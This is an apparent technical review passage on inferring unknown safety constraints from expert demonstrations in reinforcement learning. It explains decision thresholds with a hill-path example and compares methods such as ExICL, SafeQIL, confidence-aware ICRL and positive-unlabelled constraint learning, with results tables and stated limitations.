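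Demonstrations may not vary enough if the demonstrators differ only in taste. In the grid test from *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, the people who liked grass and those who liked rocks all travelled from the top-left corner to the bottom-right, so the method still marked open tiles away from their routes as forbidden. One of these tiles was near the top-right corner, and a few trips ending there would have helped more than additional trips by either group.

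Pooling tasks also requires the constraint to be the same in all of them. If the recordings include an ambulance crew driving through red lights, a learner that assumes every expert obeys one shared rule can't forbid anyone from running red lights. The designer has to leave out such recordings or tell the learner when the exception applies.

Kim and colleagues' method also needs known task rewards and a simulator or other environment for training the policies. Without the rewards, varied demonstrations still show which places are safe, but it is much harder to tell what the experts gave up.

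### Returning several constraints

If the evidence still fits more than one constraint, a method can report several of them instead of choosing one. Yue and colleagues define the feasible cost set, which contains every cost function consistent with the expert's behaviour. For the three routes, it would include costs that forbid only the bridge and costs that also forbid the hill path. Showing a designer both would at least make it clear that the evidence doesn't settle whether the hill path is forbidden.

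In *Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) look for such alternatives in continuous problems. They argue that even if a learner finds the minimal constraint, the experts may not have been following it. Their method, ExICL, produces a varied set of constraints for a person to choose from.

Testing a candidate constraint normally means training a new policy under it, which is slow. ExICL instead trains a diffusion model to generate trajectories like those in a fixed dataset. The model starts from random noise and refines it step by step, and at each step ExICL steers the trajectory towards high reward and away from whatever the candidate constraint penalizes. If the finished trajectory matches an expert's, ExICL accepts the candidate. Otherwise it adjusts the constraint and tries again. After accepting a constraint,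 it adds a training term that pushes the next one to score the same actions differently.

In three simulated mazes, policies that used ExICL's constraints had almost no violations and earned the highest possible reward. In the half-cheetah task, ExICL earned a reward of 5,298 before its first violation, compared with 2,315 for ICSDICE. In the ant task, the two earned about the same. Like ICSDICE, ExICL learns from the trajectories of non-expert people or policies as well as from safe demonstrations.

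The method returns only a sample of the constraints that fit the data. Even if every constraint in the sample permits the hill path, another that fits the data could forbid it. The solver check used by Chou and colleagues covers every possibility, but only on a grid small enough for the solver to handle.

It is also hard to judge how different the constraints in a set are. Zhao and colleagues measured variety by how much the constraints differed in the costs they assigned to the same trajectories. The costs varied most for trajectories that broke the rules, and they explain that any cost above the limit is enough to exclude such a trajectory. Ten constraints that all forbid the bridge at different costs would count as varied by this measure, although none of them helps the designer decide about the hill path.

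## Methods that grade the unseen by degree

A learner that can't tell whether the hill path is safe can estimate how likely it is to be unsafe, then decide whether to use it by weighing the harm of taking an unsafe path against the harm of avoiding a safe one. The forbid-the-unseen and minimal-constraint rules are the two extremes of this calculation.

### One threshold for both rules

Let p be the chance that the hill path is unsafe, L the loss from a violation and G the loss from a needless prohibition. Permitting the path has an expected loss of pL, and forbidding it has an expected loss of (1 − p)G. The learner should therefore forbid the path when

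$$p>\frac{G}{L+G}$$

The threshold is 1 percent if a violation is 99 times as bad as a needless prohibition, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 50 percent if the two are equally bad.

Suppose one in twenty paths like this is dangerous, so p starts at 5 percent. Each traveller who takes the road raises p slightly.

| Road trips, with none over the hill | Chance the path is unsafe | Threshold 1 percent | Threshold 10 percent | Threshold 50 percent |
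|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 percent | forbid | permit | permit |
| 10 | 6 percent | forbid | permit | permit |
| 100 | 24 percent | forbid | forbid | permit |
| 250 | 83 percent | forbid | forbid | forbid |

The learner starts to forbid the path after 42 trips with a threshold of 10 percent, and after 163 with a threshold of 50 percent. If the bridge's chance of being unsafe also starts at 5 percent, it reaches about 78 percent after two trips, so the learner soon forbids the bridge at all three thresholds.

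As violations become worse relative to needless prohibitions, the threshold approaches zero. The learner then forbids everything that has any chance of being unsafe and allows only what the demonstrators did, which is the forbid-the-unseen rule. As needless prohibitions become relatively worse, the threshold approaches 100 percent, and the learner forbids only what is almost certainly unsafe. If the demonstrators are perfect optimizers, it forbids the bridge but not the hill path, which matches the minimal-constraint rule. Perfect optimizers would skip the path whether or not it was safe, so p would stay at 5 percent.

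The learner should apply the threshold to whole plans. Suppose the bridge route is known to be unsafe, and there is a 50 percent chance that the approach lane is the cause and a 50 percent chance that the span is. A learner with a threshold of 60 percent that judged the two separately would permit both, and would then take a route it knew to be unsafe.

### Finding the losses and the prior

The losses depend on the task. On the trip to the hut, the hill path is better than the safe track by 5. If a rockfall would mean a loss of 95, the threshold is 5 percent, and a learner that estimates the danger at 6 percent takes the track. If the road has flooded and staying put would be 50 worse than a safe trip over the hill, the threshold rises to 34 percent, and the same learner goes over the hill. A map that marks the path only as forbidden or allowed can't support both decisions, which is a good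 reason to store the 6 percent estimate instead.

The calculation also needs a defensible prior, meaning the chance of danger before anyone looks at the recordings. After ten road trips, a prior of 0.5 percent gives a p of 0.6 percent, while a prior of 50 percent gives 55 percent. With a threshold of 10 percent, a learner with the lower prior permits the path and a learner with the higher prior forbids it, from the same data. Safe recordings can't show how common hidden dangers are. A designer might have accident records for mountain paths, but there is no similar record of all the unwritten rules in a kitchen.

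The losses are no easier to set, because someone has to judge how many wasted trips are as bad as one accident. Practical methods therefore tend to replace p, the prior or the losses with something easier to supply.

### SafeQIL: a penalty for unfamiliar states

SafeQIL, the 2026 method in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, grades states by their resemblance to the demonstrations instead of by a probability of danger. The agent knows the task reward and practises in a simulator while a network called a discriminator learns to tell demonstrated states from those the agent visits. The discriminator gives each state s a score φ(s) between 0 and 1, which estimates the chance that the state came from the demonstrations.

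In an unfamiliar state, SafeQIL replaces the task reward with a penalty of log φ(s). This is −0.1 at a score of 0.9, −0.7 at 0.5 and −4.6 at 0.01. Most states are neither completely familiar nor completely unfamiliar, so each step counts as a blend of the task reward r and the penalty:

$$\phi(s)\,r(s,a)+\big(1-\phi(s)\big)\log\phi(s)$$

A large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty. At a score of 0.1, a reward of 10 counts as −1.1, but a reward of 30 counts as +0.9.

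To limit this, SafeQIL also caps the value of unfamiliar states. It looks up a similar demonstrated state and estimates the total future reward from doing what the demonstrator did there. If the agent's estimate Q(s, a) is higher than this cap, training adds

$$\big(1-\phi(s)\big)\big(Q(s,a)-\text{cap}\big)^2$$

to the error that the network tries to reduce. Suppose the step with a reward of 30 leads to a future worth 20, for a total of 20.9 after the blending. With a cap of 12, the best compromise between the two targets is 16.7. The cap lowers the estimate but doesn't enforce a strict limit. The paper proves that unfamiliar states are worth no more than demonstrated ones only for a learner that classes each state as simply safe or unsafe, and acknowledges that graded scores lose this guarantee.

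(As printed, the formula for finding the "closest" demonstrated state picks the one with the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar. This is presumably a slip.)

SafeQIL lowers the value of unfamiliar states, unlike pessimistic methods that lower the value of unfamiliar actions. An action that leads back to familiar states still has a higher value than one that leads further away, so an agent that has drifted off course favors returning. A rule that forbids every action in an unfamiliar state would leave the agent no action to take.

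However, the score reflects how common a state is in the demonstrations relative to the agent's experience, not the chance that the state is safe. An ideal discriminator gives 0.5 to any state that is equally common in both, so if the agent's experience matched the demonstrations perfectly, every state would score 0.5 and incur a penalty. The hill path would get the same low score whether or not rocks fall on it.

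### Four tasks and a careful human

The researchers tested SafeQIL on four Safety Gymnasium tasks. For each task, a person used a keyboard to record 40 demonstrations with no safety cost. They trained each method with three random seeds and tested it in 40 episodes. Each table entry gives the average reward, then the average safety cost.

| Method | PointGoal1 | PointCircle2 | CarButton1 | CarPush2 |
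|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 11.4 / 0 | 24.3 / 0 | 14.1 / 0 | 7.5 / 0 |
| No constraint | 27.5 / 49.2 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 19.5 / 299.3 | 1.5 / 245.4 |
| SafeQIL | 5.3 / 34.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | −3.8 / 70.1 | −0.6 / 57.2 |
| VICRL | 21.9 / 63.0 | 26.3 / 5.5 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −9.1 / 55.8 |
| Imitation | 7.2 / 44.8 | 11.9 / 34.0 | 0.1 / 98.2 | 0.8 / 88.0 |

SafeQIL had a lower cost on every task than the unconstrained agent and than Anwar and colleagues' method with either of the two reported settings.

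VICRL, the variational method, was much less consistent. On PointGoal1, where the robot must get past several obstacles, its cost was higher than the unconstrained agent's. Part of this comes from the underlying training algorithm, which had a cost of 57.2 on that task without any constraint. On CarButton1, VICRL's cost was half SafeQIL's, but its reward fell to −14.1. On PointCircle2, where the only constraints are boundaries, it was clearly the best method, with about the same reward as SafeQIL and less than a fifth of the cost.

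The human incurred no cost on any task and earned far more reward than SafeQIL on three of them, which makes SafeQIL's compromise less impressive. SafeQIL's rewards on the two car tasks were negative, so it had not learned to do them well either. Its cost on CarButton1 also varied so much between seeds that the standard deviation, 73.0, was larger than the average.

On PointGoal1, SafeQIL earns 22.2 fewer units of reward than the unconstrained agent and incurs 14.9 fewer units of cost. This compromise is worthwhile only if a unit of cost is at least 1.5 times as bad as a unit of reward is good. But if cost is weighted at 1.5 times reward, SafeQIL's overall score is about −46, so leaving the robot switched off would be better than using either agent.

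The researchers also removed parts of SafeQIL one at a time on PointGoal1. Removing the penalty for unfamiliar states raised the average cost from 34.2 to 45.0. Removing the cap lowered it to 29.0, although the cost varied more between seeds. These results therefore support the penalty more than the cap.

More demonstrations did not reliably lower SafeQIL's cost. With 40, 80, 160 and 320 demonstrations, the cost was 34.2, 29.5, 34.1 and 43.9 on PointGoal1, and 57.2, 58.1, 100.1 and 77.3 on CarPush2. The researchers suggest that the demonstrator's driving style changed between recording sessions, so the demonstrations showed conflicting actions in similar states.

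The researchers tuned SafeQIL and the other methods to improve the balance between reward and true cost, so a designer with only safe recordings may get worse results.

### Asking for a level of confidence

A designer who can't put a number on the losses may still be able to choose how cautious the learner should be. The method in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* takes a confidence level and looks for a constraint that, with that probability, is at least as strict as the true one. For a single place that is either safe or unsafe, 90 percent confidence means permitting it only if the chance of danger is at most 10 percent. A designer who considered a violation nine times as bad as a needless prohibition would use the same threshold.

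For each trip, the method estimates the share of people who would call it safe. It represents its uncertainty about that share with a Beta distribution, as VICRL does for its scores. For 90 percent confidence, it uses the 10th percentile of the distribution as the trip's score. That percentile is 0.77 for Beta(9, 1) and 0.86 for Beta(90, 10), which has the same average but represents more evidence. More evidence can therefore loosen the constraint without lowering the confidence level.

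The method compares the trip with every demonstration. Each comparison adds a fraction of a count for or against the trip being safe, and the totals determine the Beta distribution.

The percentile applies to one trip at a time, which is weaker than confidence in the whole constraint. If a learner permits 20 unrelated places that each have a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, the chance that all of them are safe is only about 12 percent.

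The researchers tested the method on five simulated robots and two highway tasks. At 70 percent confidence, the violation rate during training fell below 30 percent for every robot except the pendulum. They also tried confidence levels of 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent on the walker, with 150 demonstrations. Higher confidence led to fewer violations but less reward. Across their tasks, they found that 70 to 80 percent gave the best balance.

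These violation rates fit the chosen confidence levels but don't confirm them, because an agent can avoid violations even under a constraint that is too loose.

The method can also help a designer decide whether to collect more demonstrations. The designer sets a confidence level and a minimum reward, then trains the agent under the resulting constraint. If the agent earns less than the minimum, the designer collects more demonstrations and tries again. This test is practical because the designer only has to measure reward. On the walker, at 80 percent confidence, reward rose as the number of demonstrations increased from 100 to 200 to 300, and the violation rate eventually fell below 20 percent in each case.

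The paper acknowledges that a policy may still violate the true constraint at any confidence level. Comparing every trip with every demonstration is also slow, and the robot experiments took about 80 hours on average. Zhang and colleagues point out that uncertainty-aware methods like this one still need online data. Collecting that data in a simulator does no harm, but on a real robot the agent might violate the constraint while learning it.

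### Treating the unseen as unlabelled

Positive-unlabelled learning avoids counting everything the learner does as unsafe. It trains on data in which some examples are labelled positive and the rest are unlabelled. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, use demonstrated states as the positive examples and leave the states the learner visits unlabelled, since some are safe and others are not.

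They first train an ordinary classifier to estimate g(s), the chance that a state came from the demonstrations. They then correct it using f, the share of safe states in the data that have a label:

$$P(\text{safe}\mid s)=\frac{g(s)}{f}$$

Suppose f is 0.4 and a state scores 0.3. An ordinary classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 would forbid the state, but its corrected chance of being safe is 75 percent. Moving the cut-off to half of f, or 0.2, permits it. That cut-off treats forbidding a safe state and permitting an unsafe one as equally bad. If permitting an unsafe state is nine times as bad, a state must have a 90 percent chance of being safe to be permitted, so the cut-off becomes 0.36 and the learner forbids this one.

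The correction assumes that every safe state is equally likely to have a label, which would mean the demonstrators and the learner behave alike wherever the constraint doesn't matter. A state the demonstrators never visit has a g of zero, so the formula makes it certainly unsafe whatever f is. Peng and Billard reduce this problem by using only trips that earn at least as much as the demonstrations. Trips over the hill earn less than road trips, so they would never enter the training data as possible violations.

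The designer can base f on the highest score the classifier gives to a demonstrated state, or on a belief about how much of the unvisited space is forbidden. Peng and Billard tuned it by hand. The choice of f plays much the same role as the prior in the loss calculation, and is just as hard to justify from safe recordings.

Changing the cut-off can matter as much as changing the method. In the half-cheetah test from Anwar and colleagues' paper, a simple classifier earned less reward than their method. Peng and Billard reran the test and found that both had learned about equally accurate constraints. The classifier penalized even states that the experts visited as often as the learner did, so the penalty weight kept rising. When Peng and Billard counted only scores below 0.2 as violations, the classifier earned as much reward as the other method.

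Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, avoid the assumption about labels by leaving most doubtful states out of the training data. They take the learner's high-reward trips and label a state unsafe if it is further than a chosen distance from the nearest demonstrated states. They also give this label to the state on each trip that is closest to those already labelled unsafe, because the real boundary may lie nearer to the demonstrations. A classifier then learns from the demonstrations and the states labelled unsafe, and most of the doubtful states between them stay unlabelled.

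A larger chosen distance gives a more permissive constraint. At zero, the method treats nearly every undemonstrated state as unsafe. For obstacles, the distance roughly corresponds to how far the demonstrators stayed from them. For the half-cheetah, whose state has 18 numbers with different units, Peng and Billard guessed that about 80 percent of the states reached by an unconstrained agent were unsafe, and set the distance to match. They consider a choice of this kind unavoidable because the problem is ill-posed.

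In one test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a goal without hitting tall cylinders, after learning from ten demonstrations. The learned constraint covered 94 percent of the unsafe space, and the arm violated the true constraint in only 0.47 percent of steps. But 52 percent of the space the learned constraint forbade was safe.
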